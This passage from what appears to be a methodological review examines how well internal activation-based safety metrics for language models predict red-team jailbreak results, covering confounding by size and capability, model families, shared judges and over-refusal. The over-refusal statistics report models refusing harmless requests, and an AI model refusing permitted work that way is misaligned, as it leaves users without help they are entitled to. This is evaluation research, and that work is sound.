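This calculation conflicts with the paper's statement that agreement stays high across the larger pool, but it does not show which is right. Lin and colleagues may have normalized the ratios in a way they don't document, although neither ratio alone gives much higher agreement (0.18 for the jailbreak-refusal ratio and −0.10 for the other). The printed safety score is also not a plain average of the 21 protocols. For Llama-2-13b-chat, the score is 75.4 and the average is 83.4. Two models share the same values for both ratios, which may be a copying error. To resolve the conflict, Lin and colleagues would need to publish the scores behind their plots, the rule for choosing the subsets and tau for the full pool.

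## Model size, model family and simpler predictors

Model size could explain some of the agreement that Lin and colleagues report, since larger models may do better on both N-GLARE and red teaming. Size would then be a confound, a third variable that influences both measures and so makes them agree.

### How size could make two measures agree

A causal diagram helps to separate the possible sources of agreement. Each arrow stands for an influence:

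- internal metric ← safety → red-team score
- internal metric ← model size → red-team score

Differences in model size could produce the same rank correlation as differences in safety, even if safety had no influence on the metric. Size probably acts mostly through capability, meaning how well a model handles difficult tasks in general. Capability also depends on the training data and method.

There is some evidence that model size affects internal metrics. Many of these metrics measure how well a model's activations separate two kinds of text, and larger models usually have longer activation vectors. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) trained linear probes to recognize positive and negative emotions. A linear probe is a classifier that draws a flat boundary through activation space. The probes were clearly more accurate on emotions left out of training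 when the model's activation vectors had more than about 2,000 numbers. The experiment used emotions instead of harmful requests because the smaller models had no safety-trained versions.

A model may not need safety training to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared three base models, which had only been pretrained on large amounts of text, with their safety-trained versions. It measured separation by the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained ones. A well-pretrained model that refuses nothing could therefore score high on a metric based on separation.

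*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) is more encouraging for the defender. It studied weights instead of activations and found that safety training makes the weights behind harmful responses easier to disable without damaging other abilities. But the separation between harmful responses and other abilities also increased with model size, so a metric that captured it would reflect both safety training and size.

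The evidence that size affects the red-team score is less consistent. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets resist a fixed attacker better, but capability is not the same as size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR across seven models, with a p-value of 0.12. Attacks succeeded 18.4 percent of the time against the 8-billion-parameter (8B) Llama-3.1 and 30.8 percent against the 3B Llama-3.2, but 62.0 percent against the 7B Mistral, so the difference between developers was larger than the difference between sizes.

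*JailBound* (2026) found no steady trend with size within three series of models. The 14B Qwen2.5, 9B Qwen3.5 and 12B Gemma models each had a higher ASR than the smaller and larger models tested from the same series. Size can't explain a metric's agreement with red-team rankings where size doesn't predict those rankings.

A nonsignificant correlation with size does not rule out size as a confound. With seven models, the 95 percent interval around −0.64 runs from about −0.95 to 0.31, so the real association could be very strong. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* quotes examples of this mistake from published papers, in which researchers concluded that a variable could not have confounded a result because its association was not significant.

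### Seven sizes of Qwen2.5

The appendix to the N-GLARE paper lists seven sizes of Qwen2.5, which allows a small test. The jailbreak ratio below compares how far jailbreaks and plain harmful requests move a model away from benign conversation. N-GLARE averages this ratio with the one for jailbreak and refusal conversations.

| Parameters | Jailbreak ratio | Refusal ratio | N-GLARE | Overall safety score |
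|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.178 | 0.572 | 0.375 | 44.1 |
| 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.673 | 0.489 | 52.4 |
| 3B | 0.369 | 0.378 | 0.373 | 51.2 |
| 7B | 0.441 | 0.535 | 0.488 | 55.2 |
| 14B | 0.404 | 0.459 | 0.432 | 68.6 |
| 32B | 0.523 | 0.475 | 0.499 | 68.8 |
| 72B | 0.627 | 0.553 | 0.590 | 79.4 |

The number of parameters, which anyone can read off the model's name, has a Spearman's rho of 0.96 with the safety score. That is higher than the rho for the jailbreak ratio (0.93) or N-GLARE (0.82).

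Partial correlation is the usual way to ask whether two measures still agree once a third variable is taken into account. One predicts X from Z with a straight line, predicts Y from Z in the same way, and correlates what the predictions miss. The result depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

r(X, Y given Z) = (r(X, Y) − r(X, Z) r(Y, Z)) / √((1 − r(X, Z)²)(1 − r(Y, Z)²)).

For the jailbreak ratio and the safety score, given size, the numerator is 0.929 − 0.964 × 0.964, and the partial correlation is −0.02. Within this family, the ratio adds nothing to size as a predictor of the safety score. N-GLARE has a correlation of only 0.68 with size, so its partial correlation with the safety score is 0.86. Someone could dismiss or defend the metric by choosing which of the two partial correlations to report.

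Seven models are too few to settle the question. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.82 to 0.81 for the jailbreak ratio and from about −0.04 to 0.99 for N-GLARE. N-GLARE's 0.86 also depends on a single pair of models. Ranking the models by size gives the same order as ranking them by safety score, except that the 1.5B and 3B models are swapped. N-GLARE puts those two in the same order as the safety score, but their safety scores differ by 1.2 points. If the 3B model had scored slightly higher than the 1.5B one, size would have predicted the order perfectly and there would have been nothing left for N-GLARE to explain.

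The correlations also depend on the choice of safety score. As with Llama-2-13b-chat, the 72B model's overall score (79.4) is not the plain average of its attack results (about 86). If we use the plain average for all seven models, rho falls to 0.86 for size and to 0.75 for both the jailbreak ratio and N-GLARE. The partial correlations given size become −0.56 for the ratio and 0.45 for N-GLARE.

Outside the Qwen family, size can be a poor predictor of safety. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an overall safety score of 80.0, while the 70B version has 59.4. Yet N-GLARE scores the 70B model much higher, at 0.62 against 0.16. We would expect this if N-GLARE tracked size instead of safety, though one pair is very weak evidence. These values come from the first version of the paper, which Lin and colleagues revised in January 2026.

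### A score that adds up over layers

Sometimes the connection to size is in the formula itself. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, propose a Geometric Fragility Score (GFS), which is meant to indicate how easily further training will undo a model's refusals. A higher score means a more fragile model. In each layer, they look for the direction along which the safety-trained model's activations vary most compared with those of its base model. The score for a model with L layers is

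GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) × |d_ℓ| × (1 − c_ℓ).

The sum runs over layers ℓ from 1 to L. The term |d_ℓ| is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average harmful and average harmless prompt along that direction. The term c_ℓ is the absolute cosine between that direction and the layer's refusal direction, defined as for RAS.

The weights ℓ/L add up to (L + 1)/2, which is 16.5 for a 32-layer model and 32.5 for a 64-layer model. If |d_ℓ| × (1 − c_ℓ) were 0.1 in every layer of both models, the first would score 1.65 and the second 3.25. The second model would look almost twice as fragile only because it is deeper. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects depth.

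Depth does not dominate the paper's ranking of 16 models. The deepest, Qwen-2.5-32B with 64 layers, is only the tenth most fragile. The Spearman correlation between the number of layers (L) and the GFS, calculated from the paper's table, is about −0.45, so deeper models tended to look slightly less fragile. But dividing each score by (L + 1)/2 still changes the order. Qwen-2.5-14B drops from fifth place to about eleventh, and from the most fragile of the four Qwen models to the third most fragile. A low correlation with depth across the pool therefore doesn't rule out an effect of depth on individual comparisons.

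### Imperfect measures of capability

With more models, partial correlation can give a more precise answer, and general ability can explain much of the agreement. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 45 models that read both images and text. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.66, which would be respectable for a safety metric. It fell to 0.09 after the researchers controlled for general ability, measured as a model's average score on the remaining tasks. For pairs of tasks that required the same kind of ability, the average after this control was higher, at 0.38.

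However, the method assumes that we have measured the confound accurately. Suppose a safety proxy and the red-team score each correlate 0.9 with capability and are otherwise unrelated. They will correlate 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, with each other. If we knew every model's true capability, the partial correlation would be zero, as it should be. But suppose we have only a benchmark score with a reliability of 0.7. Noise then lowers both correlations with capability to 0.9 × √0.7, or 0.753, and the partial correlation becomes

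(0.81 − 0.753²) / (1 − 0.753²) = 0.243 / 0.433 = 0.56.

Capability explains all of the agreement between the proxy and red teaming. A researcher would probably report, incorrectly, that the proxy predicts safety "even after controlling for capability".

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation over 120 days was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, the analysis with heat ratings found a spurious relationship 92 percent of the time.

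Collecting more data makes this error more likely, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In the capability example, the 95 percent interval around 0.56 is 0.30 to 0.74 with 40 models and 0.49 to 0.62 with 400. Both intervals exclude the correct value, zero. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were usually most common at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, but remained frequent at 0.8 when the sample or the confounding influence was large.

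They recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly. In simple cases, one can instead divide each correlation with capability by the square root of the benchmark's reliability before computing the partial correlation, but this works only if the reliability estimate is accurate. Here, the correct reliability of 0.7 gives a partial correlation of zero. Assuming 0.8 gives a false partial correlation of 0.35, and assuming 0.6 gives −2.5, which is impossible because a correlation can't be below −1.

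A better approach is to measure capability well. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave an early method in *Safetywashing*. They collected results on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across models. This sum was their capability score, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the results of 26 chat models. They then computed its Spearman correlation with several benchmarks that researchers had presented as measures of safety or alignment. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

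Those models are several generations old, so the coefficients are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. If we take that as the reliability of a single benchmark, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 12 of them together a reliability of about 0.96. In the example above, controlling for one such benchmark would leave a false partial correlation of 0.58, while controlling for all 12 would leave about 0.15.

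The number of parameters is a poor substitute for a capability score because it is only loosely related to capability. Ren and colleagues gave Llama-3 8B a capability score of 1.10, compared with 0.54 for Falcon 40B and −1.86 for Llama-2 7B. A study that controls only for size would therefore leave much of the influence of capability in its results, where it would look like evidence for the metric.

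### When control removes the real effect

Controlling for size can also make a good metric look worse than it is. Larger models may resist attacks because they recognize harmful requests in disguise, and the metric may measure exactly this recognition. In that case, size affects recognition, which in turn affects both the metric and the red-team score. Controlling for size then removes most of the differences in recognition, and so most of the evidence that the metric detects them.

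Suppose recognition correlates 0.9 with size, the metric and the red-team score each correlate 0.9 with recognition, and size has no other influence on either. The metric and the red-team score then correlate 0.81, and each also correlates 0.81 with size. The partial correlation given size is

(0.81 − 0.81²) / (1 − 0.81²) = 0.45.

This is lower than the 0.56 for the proxy that was connected to safety only through capability. We therefore can't tell from a partial correlation alone which kind of metric we have. We also need to know how size affects safety and how well we have measured the variables.

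*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, a paper on predicting traits from brain measurements, argues that what counts as a confound depends on the research question, not on the data. If a developer wants to choose among several 8B models, differences in size are irrelevant and a good study should remove their effect. If a regulator wants to know which models on the market are easiest to attack, and small models really are easier, removing the effect of size would discard useful information. If the goal is only to predict red-team scores, size is a rival predictor that requires no testing.

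The same paper warns that controlling for many variables at once can remove the signal completely. If a study of 36 models controlled for size, capability, release date and developer, it would have little variation left to analyze. Comparing models of similar size from different developers, and then models of different sizes from the same developer, would probably be more informative.

### Agreement between and within families

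A model family is a group of models that share a base model, a developer or a training recipe. A metric can rank families correctly while getting the order within every family wrong. Here are three invented families of three models each:

| Family | Internal metric | Red-team score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 |
| Q | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 |
| R | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 |

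Spearman's rho is 0.8 across all nine models but −1 within each family. The metric would help a customer choose a developer, but a developer using it to choose between versions of its own model would always pick the least safe one.

Less extreme cases can also mislead. If differences between families make up a share h of the variance in both measures, the overall Pearson correlation is

r = h × r(between) + (1 − h) × r(within),

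where r(between) is the correlation between family averages and r(within) is the correlation between the models' departures from those averages. With h = 0.7, a correlation of 0.95 between families and none within them, the overall correlation is 0.67. This could happen if one developer's models shared a style of training that affected the metric and, for unrelated reasons, had been through more safety training.

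In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) carried out the kind of analysis that safety metrics need, although they studied languages instead of safety. They tested whether internal metrics of how far a model shares its representations across languages could predict how well it applies training in English to other languages, using 21 base models from five families.

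Two of the metrics looked about equally predictive at first. ANC measures whether individual neurons respond alike to the same sentence in two languages, and its Spearman correlation with success was 0.84. ILO measures how often a token's nearest neighbors in activation space belong to other languages, and its correlation was 0.90. After controlling for the logarithm of model size, both correlations were 0.84.

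The researchers then shuffled the success scores, but only among models of the same family. This keeps the differences between families but destroys any relationship between a metric and the scores within a family. If a metric's correlation with the scores comes only from differences between families, it should not stand out from the shuffled correlations. Only 1.4 percent of the shuffled correlations were at least as high as the real one for ILO, compared with 40 percent for ANC. Controlling for size had not revealed this difference, because families differ in much more than size.

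ANC may still work within families, since a within-family test on 21 models has little power and one of the five families had only a single model. But this evidence doesn't justify using ANC to choose between sizes of one model.

The SKIN-DEEP results have a similar weakness. Five of the models that Lee and colleagues trained further on harmless examples initially refused nearly all harmful requests. After 200 examples, four complied with every harmful request, while Gemma-2-9B complied with 68 percent on average. Gemma also had the lowest GFS of the five, and Lee and colleagues present this as a link between the score and later behavior. But Gemma was the only member of its family in the test, so anything peculiar to Gemma models could explain the result. Even if the GFS were unrelated to fragility, Gemma would have had a one in five chance of having the lowest score.

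### How many models a family is worth

Related models also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that the behavior of 41 open models clustered strongly by family and by overall accuracy. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 vision-language models, the average correlation between two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. That figure is based on answers to individual questions, so it doesn't apply directly to a correlation between two scores per model.

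For such a correlation, we need the intraclass correlation of each measure, which is the share of its variance that lies between families. It is also the correlation we would expect between two models from the same family. If every family has m models, and the intraclass correlations of the metric and the red-team score are a and b, then n models carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ab)

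independent ones. The formula multiplies a by b because clustering distorts the correlation only if both measures cluster. It holds exactly only when the true correlation is zero, but it gives a reasonable idea of the loss. For 40 models in eight families of five, the results are as follows.

| Intraclass correlation of both measures | Equivalent number of independent models | 95 percent interval for a Spearman of 0.8 |
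|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 0.58 to 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.38 to 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.21 to 0.96 |

An experiment by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, suggests that 0.7 is plausible. For each of 25 pretraining data recipes, they took three 1B models pretrained with different random seeds. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. They measured how often each one failed to refuse a large set of jailbreaks.

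The data recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32 percent, and the order of the safety training for the remaining 19 percent. Two models with the same pretraining run therefore had an intraclass correlation of about 0.81, and two that shared only a recipe had one of about 0.49. In practice, these correlations could be higher, because developers also differ in their safety training, which would make families more distinct, or lower, because most families include several sizes, which would make their members less alike.

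Including stripped models makes the members of a family even less alike, so the intraclass correlation of the ASR in the RAS study is probably low.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for families without needing an intraclass correlation. It works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that the researcher draws whole families instead of individual models and includes every model in each family drawn. Chang and colleagues did this with their data recipes. They had 150 models but only 25 recipes to draw from, so the interval for the recipe's 49 percent share of the variance ran from 12 to 70 percent.

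The method can't give a reliable interval when there are very few families. Eight families allow 6,435 different combinations to be drawn, but three, as in the RAS study, allow only ten. More computing doesn't solve this problem, so the researcher needs more families.

A leave-one-family-out test checks whether one family is responsible for the result. The researcher removes each family in turn and recalculates the correlation. When Holmström and colleagues removed OPT, a family trained almost entirely on English, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.78 for ILO and from 0.84 to 0.64 for ANC. A stricter version tests how well the metric works on a new family, since few developers would need a metric that works only on families whose red-team scores helped calibrate it. The researcher chooses layers, weights and calibration settings without using any models from one family, then scores that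 family and compares the results with red teaming.

### What simpler tests already predict

Even if a metric passes all these tests, a simpler one may work as well. Psychologists call what a new measure adds to existing ones its incremental validity. Size alone ranked the seven Qwen2.5 models by safety better than N-GLARE did. Direct prompting with plain harmful requests is a stronger alternative than size.

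Beyer and colleagues studied 33 models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many of these were fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their coefficients for direct prompting and two other cheap attacks come from a comparison across six model families, not from the whole pool:

| Test | Spearman | Kendall | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1 |
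| Changing the numerical input vectors directly | 0.90 | 0.73 | 5 |
| Starting the model's answer with words of agreement | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1 |
| All six attack methods | – | – | 1,731 |

In the abstract of a later workshop version of the paper, Beyer and colleagues give their best Spearman correlation as 0.97. Their best Pearson correlation changed from 0.87 to 0.86. These coefficients are less precise than they look because they are based on only six model families. The agreement may also be inflated because the plain requests use the same wording and judges as the full attack.

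Still, direct prompting is a demanding baseline. For 300 requests on one high-end processor, the full attack takes about 144 hours and direct prompting takes about five minutes. An internal metric that takes 99 percent less time than red teaming may therefore be no faster than direct prompting. For a single Llama variant, RAS was barely faster than the behavioral test that Huang and colleagues used as their criterion, which was a form of direct prompting.

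To show that a metric adds something to direct prompting, researchers would have to predict the red-team score from direct prompting alone, then from direct prompting and the metric together. If direct prompting correlates 0.94 with red teaming, it explains 88.4 percent of the variance in red-team scores. Adding a metric that correlates 0.80 with both red teaming and direct prompting would raise this only to 89.0 percent. Adding one that correlates 0.80 with red teaming but only 0.60 with direct prompting would raise it to 97.1 percent. The second metric is far more useful, but a paper that reported only agreement with red teaming would give 0.80 for both.

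Internal metrics are most likely to add information when direct prompting produces no failures in several models. Those models would tie for safest, even if a determined attacker could break some of them much more easily than others. An internal metric would still give each one a different score, and the useful test would be whether those scores predict which of the tied models fail under stronger attacks.

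## Separating safety from other traits and from shared method

A metric could predict red-team scores better than model size or direct prompting does and still not measure safety. It might measure how readily a model refuses requests of any kind, or it might match the red-team scores only because both use the same prompts or the same judge. A single correlation, however high, can't distinguish these cases.

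### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed solving this problem by collecting more correlations. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit", because part of the score comes from the trait and part from the method. To separate the two parts, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every score with every other.

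In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74. The study also measured both traits with a word-association test, and the ratings and test scores for courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13. The ratings probably reflected a general impression of each child more than either trait.

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in such a matrix:

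- Different methods of measuring one trait agree well enough to be worth pursuing.
- They agree better than measures that share neither a trait nor a method.
- They agree better than measures of different traits that share a method.
- The traits are related to each other in the same pattern whichever methods one uses.

Agreement between methods is evidence of convergent validity, and the three comparisons are evidence of discriminant validity. Two measures of one trait should agree better than two measures with nothing in common, but Campbell and Fiske found that published tests frequently failed even this requirement. Psychologists still use the matrix, and Marsh and his coauthors have extended it to latent correlations, which are estimates of the correlations without measurement error.

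Studies of internal metrics usually report one trait measured by two methods, activations and judged answers. Campbell and Fiske say this fragment of the full matrix is common and tends to hide how much of the scores comes from the method.

### One correlation in two matrices

Suppose researchers measure resistance to harmful requests (R), over-refusal (O) and general capability (C) in 40 models. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and a higher O score means fewer such refusals, so higher scores are better for all three traits.

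The three methods are activations (A), judged answers (J) and multiple choice (M). In J, the models write free text and another model grades it. In M, they choose between fixed options, such as two possible replies to a harmful request. A-R is the internal metric to be validated, and J-R is the red-team score. A-O could measure how closely a model's activations on harmless requests that sound alarming resemble those on ordinary requests, and A-C could measure how well its activations separate right from wrong answers to exam questions.

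Here is an invented matrix that supports the metric, with bold type for one trait measured by two methods:

| | A-R | A-O | A-C | J-R | J-O | J-C | M-R | M-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-O | −0.18 | | | | | | | |
| A-C | 0.31 | 0.31 | | | | | | |
| J-R | **0.70** | −0.28 | 0.21 | | | | | |
| J-O | −0.28 | **0.70** | 0.21 | −0.18 | | | | |
| J-C | 0.21 | 0.21 | **0.70** | 0.31 | 0.31 | | | |
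| M-R | **0.70** | −0.28 | 0.21 | **0.70** | −0.28 | 0.21 | | |
| M-O | −0.28 | **0.70** | 0.21 | −0.28 | **0.70** | 0.21 | −0.18 | |
| M-C | 0.21 | 0.21 | **0.70** | 0.21 | 0.21 | **0.70** | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The metric correlates at 0.70 with the red-team score and at most 0.31 with any measure of another trait. Resistance and low over-refusal are negatively correlated under every method, as we would expect if cautious models refuse more of everything. Correlations between different traits are 0.10 higher when the measures share a method (0.31 versus 0.21, for instance), and Campbell and Fiske attribute this difference to the method. In this example, the trait accounts for 70 percent of the variance in each score, the method for 10 percent and noise for 20 percent.

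The metric has the same correlation with the red-team score in this matrix:

| | A-R | A-O | A-C | J-R | J-O | J-C | M-R | M-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-O | 0.77 | | | | | | | |
| A-C | 0.86 | 0.77 | | | | | | |
| J-R | **0.70** | 0.62 | 0.70 | | | | | |
| J-O | 0.36 | **0.32** | 0.36 | 0.01 | | | | |
| J-C | 0.81 | 0.72 | **0.81** | 0.75 | 0.41 | | | |
| M-R | **0.72** | 0.64 | 0.72 | **0.77** | 0.11 | 0.72 | | |
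| M-O | 0.45 | **0.40** | 0.45 | 0.09 | **0.62** | 0.45 | 0.27 | |
| M-C | 0.81 | 0.72 | **0.81** | 0.70 | 0.36 | **0.81** | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Now the metric agrees better with judged capability (0.81) than with judged resistance (0.70). The activation measure of capability also predicts the red-team score exactly as well as the metric does. Resistance and low over-refusal are unrelated in the judged answers (0.01) but strongly related in the activations (0.77), so how the traits relate depends on the method. The activation scores here depend only on capability, the method and noise, while the refusal scores from the other two methods also depend on how cautious a model is. The metric measures capability despite its name, but readers couldn't tell the two cases apart from a paper that reported only the 0.70.

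Real matrices are harder to interpret. With 40 independent models, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.70 runs from 0.50 to 0.83, so a few comparisons will probably come out wrong by chance. Campbell and Fiske also warn about pools in which some traits vary much more than others, and the RAS test set is probably one of these. All the variants in each family descend from one model of one size, so they probably differ much less in capability than in resistance. A low correlation between RAS and capability in that pool would therefore be weak evidence that RAS measures something other than capability.

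The tests also cover only the traits in the matrix, so they can't show that a metric differs from every other trait. A metric that differs from capability and over-refusal could still track the length of a model's answers, for instance.

### Agreement among 56 benchmarks

Nobody has published a full matrix for an internal metric, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis of behavioral tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, using four capability concepts, such as reasoning, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal and bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four whose rankings depended on how models formatted their answers. They computed Spearman's rho for every pair of the remaining 48.

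Benchmarks for the same capability concept usually ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked them differently, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

Among the capability benchmarks, by contrast, those labeled reasoning agreed about as well with those labeled knowledge as with each other, so the two groups don't seem to measure different traits.

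Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The average correlation between refusal and over-refusal was −0.42, with over-refusal scored as in the matrices above. It was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones, so developers may be getting better at avoiding this trade-off.

A shared judge could produce a negative correlation like this even without a trade-off. If the judge misclassifies one model's ordinary answers as refusals, that model's refusal score rises and its over-refusal score falls. But when Desai and colleagues had a different judge rescore four of the datasets, the correlation became slightly stronger, at −0.48. The correlation therefore doesn't seem to come from one judge's errors, although two judges can make the same errors.

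Researchers mostly validate internal metrics on harmful requests. A metric that measures general caution would pass that test, and a developer who relied on it would choose models that refuse too much. RAS is particularly vulnerable to this problem because it uses only harmful prompts and jailbreaks. A variant whose activations moved toward the refusal direction on every prompt, including harmless ones, would get a higher RAS. Huang and colleagues say that over-refusal needs a separate test. AQI is less vulnerable because a model that represented harmless requests as harmful would have less separation between the harmless and harmful clusters.

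Desai and colleagues also tested whether the scoring format makes benchmarks agree. They predicted the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free text checked against a fixed answer, and free text graded by a judge model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they grouped the formats into just two, judge-graded and everything else, the coefficients were 0.526 for a shared format and −0.058 for a shared concept.

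These numbers probably overstate the effect of format. Going by the paper's appendix, a judge graded nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension ones. "Both graded by a judge" therefore means almost the same as "both about refusal", and the regression can't cleanly separate the two. Only the tenth refusal benchmark, which uses multiple choice, helps to separate them. It clustered with the other multiple-choice benchmarks and had correlations of about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks. We would expect this if format had an effect, but it is only one benchmark.

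The bias benchmarks give better evidence for shared method, because several of them report separate scores for race and gender. If these scores measured racial and gender bias, gender scores from two different benchmarks should agree more than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, scores from the same benchmark agreed more, by an average of 0.72, so the benchmark's design mattered far more than whether the score was for race or gender.

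Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove that safety benchmarks are bad. Their example is the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. Safety may also have several aspects, and what counts as safe may depend on the user and the setting. In that case, a metric that disagrees with a benchmark may capture a different aspect of safety. But whoever proposes the metric should then specify which aspect they mean, because readers can no longer tell from the word "safety" which benchmarks it ought to agree with.

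Desai and colleagues have released their scores, and 43 of the 53 models have open weights. To help build a real matrix, a researcher could compute an internal metric on those 43 models and compare it with dozens of existing rankings without running any attacks.

### Shared prompts, templates and judges

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Agreement between nearly identical procedures shows only that they are reliable, but it becomes better evidence of validity as the procedures become more different. We can therefore ask what each internal metric has in common with its criterion, and whether the two would still agree if safety played no part.

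AQI depends heavily on its prompts. Borah and colleagues took the safe ones from exam questions and the unsafe ones from collections of harmful text, so the two sets differ in topic, tone and purpose as well as in harmfulness. A typical safe prompt is a question about when the Battle of Hastings occurred, and a typical unsafe one is a question about how to launder money. Any model that represents topics distinctly will separate the two sets, and training will tune the layer weights to whichever difference is largest.

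G-Eval also rewards helpfulness, so AQI could agree with it even if safety played no part. A model that represents text more clearly might score better on both. The data also overlap, because one of the three models was trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless collection, which supplied some of the unsafe prompts.

Borah and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of prompts come from different distributions and warn of spurious clusters "driven by lexical or topical biases". They kept every prompt to one line, which limits differences in length but not in topic.

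N-GLARE controls for wording better in one respect, because Lin and colleagues keep the attacker's turns the same in its jailbreak and ideal-refusal conversations. But the fixed refusal template is a different text from the replies it replaces, and different texts produce different activations in any model. The size of the difference may depend on whether the model learned to refuse in words similar to the template's. A model that did might also refuse more attacks, and N-GLARE would then agree with red teaming because of the template's familiar wording.

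The template also weakens one of the checks on N-GLARE, its correlation with the model's tendency to produce refusal words. Lin and colleagues define that tendency using phrases like "sorry" and "I can't", which a refusal template is also likely to contain. Both quantities also rise in the middle of an attack and fall toward the end, so they would correlate whatever they measured.

The jailbreak and benign conversations come from different collections, which creates the same problem as in AQI. The jailbreak ratio helps because if a model represents all benign chat as distinctive, both separations in the ratio rise and the ratio changes little. The rankings also agreed moderately well when Lin and colleagues changed the source of the conversations, so they don't come from a single dataset. They could still come from something all the attack datasets share, such as escalation over several turns.

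Lin and colleagues offer further evidence that the separation depends on safety. They trained a small classifier to distinguish the early, middle and late stages of an attack using a model's activations. It scored between 0.85 and 0.97 on safety-trained Llama models, but only about 0.33 on versions without their safety training. The low score is odd because guessing between two stages should be right half the time, and a model that never refuses still has to keep track of the conversation. If the classifier was trained on the intact models, it might fail this way on the altered ones, and the result would then be weak evidence about safety.

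Huang and colleagues calibrated RAS on attack success rates from the HEx-PHI requests, then tested it against success rates from the same requests, scored by the same judge. Suppose this judge marks Gemma's answers as harmful too often. Calibration would then give Gemma variants lower scores, rating them as less safe, and the same error would raise their measured success rates in the test. RAS and the measured success rates would therefore agree better about how Gemma compares with the other families, even if all the families were equally safe.

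This effect is probably small. The family correction, recomputed from the published scores, multiplies the drop in alignment by about 1.27 for Gemma, 1.00 for Qwen and 0.97 for Llama. Huang and colleagues found that removing it barely changed the pooled Spearman correlation. Comparisons between families still depend somewhat on the judge, because the calibration also uses ASRs to decide which variants count as badly compromised.

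RAS also has the best safeguards of the three metrics. Huang and colleagues kept the test variants out of the calibration and used separate prompts for computing the metric and measuring the ASR. They use the same prompts to find the refusal direction and to score models, so they checked whether this matters. On the original Llama, the average alignment was 0.298 with the same prompts for both steps and 0.287 with different prompts. They point out that this check doesn't show whether the rankings of other models would stay the same.

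### Negative controls

A negative control repeats a measurement where the supposed cause is absent. If the result still appears, something else must be producing it.

Desai and colleagues tested for mislabeled benchmarks by taking a benchmark's average correlation with the benchmarks for another concept and subtracting its average correlation with those for its own, ignoring the signs of the correlations. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, the result was 0.15 in favor of reasoning, which makes sense because many BBQ questions require a model to notice that a passage doesn't contain the answer. To check that the test didn't find fault with every label, they also applied it to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark they had no reason to doubt. The results ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, which strongly favored the existing label.

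#### An unrelated contrast

The simplest control for an internal metric is to run the same computation on a contrast unrelated to safety. For example, one could compute RAS with 11 questions about cooking and 11 about sport in place of the harmless and harmful requests. The resulting score might still predict which variants comply with harmful requests, because heavy fine-tuning could move a model's activations away from the original's in every direction and also weaken its refusals. RAS would then partly measure how much fine-tuning had changed the model. Huang and colleagues tested several sets of prompts, but all of them contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones.

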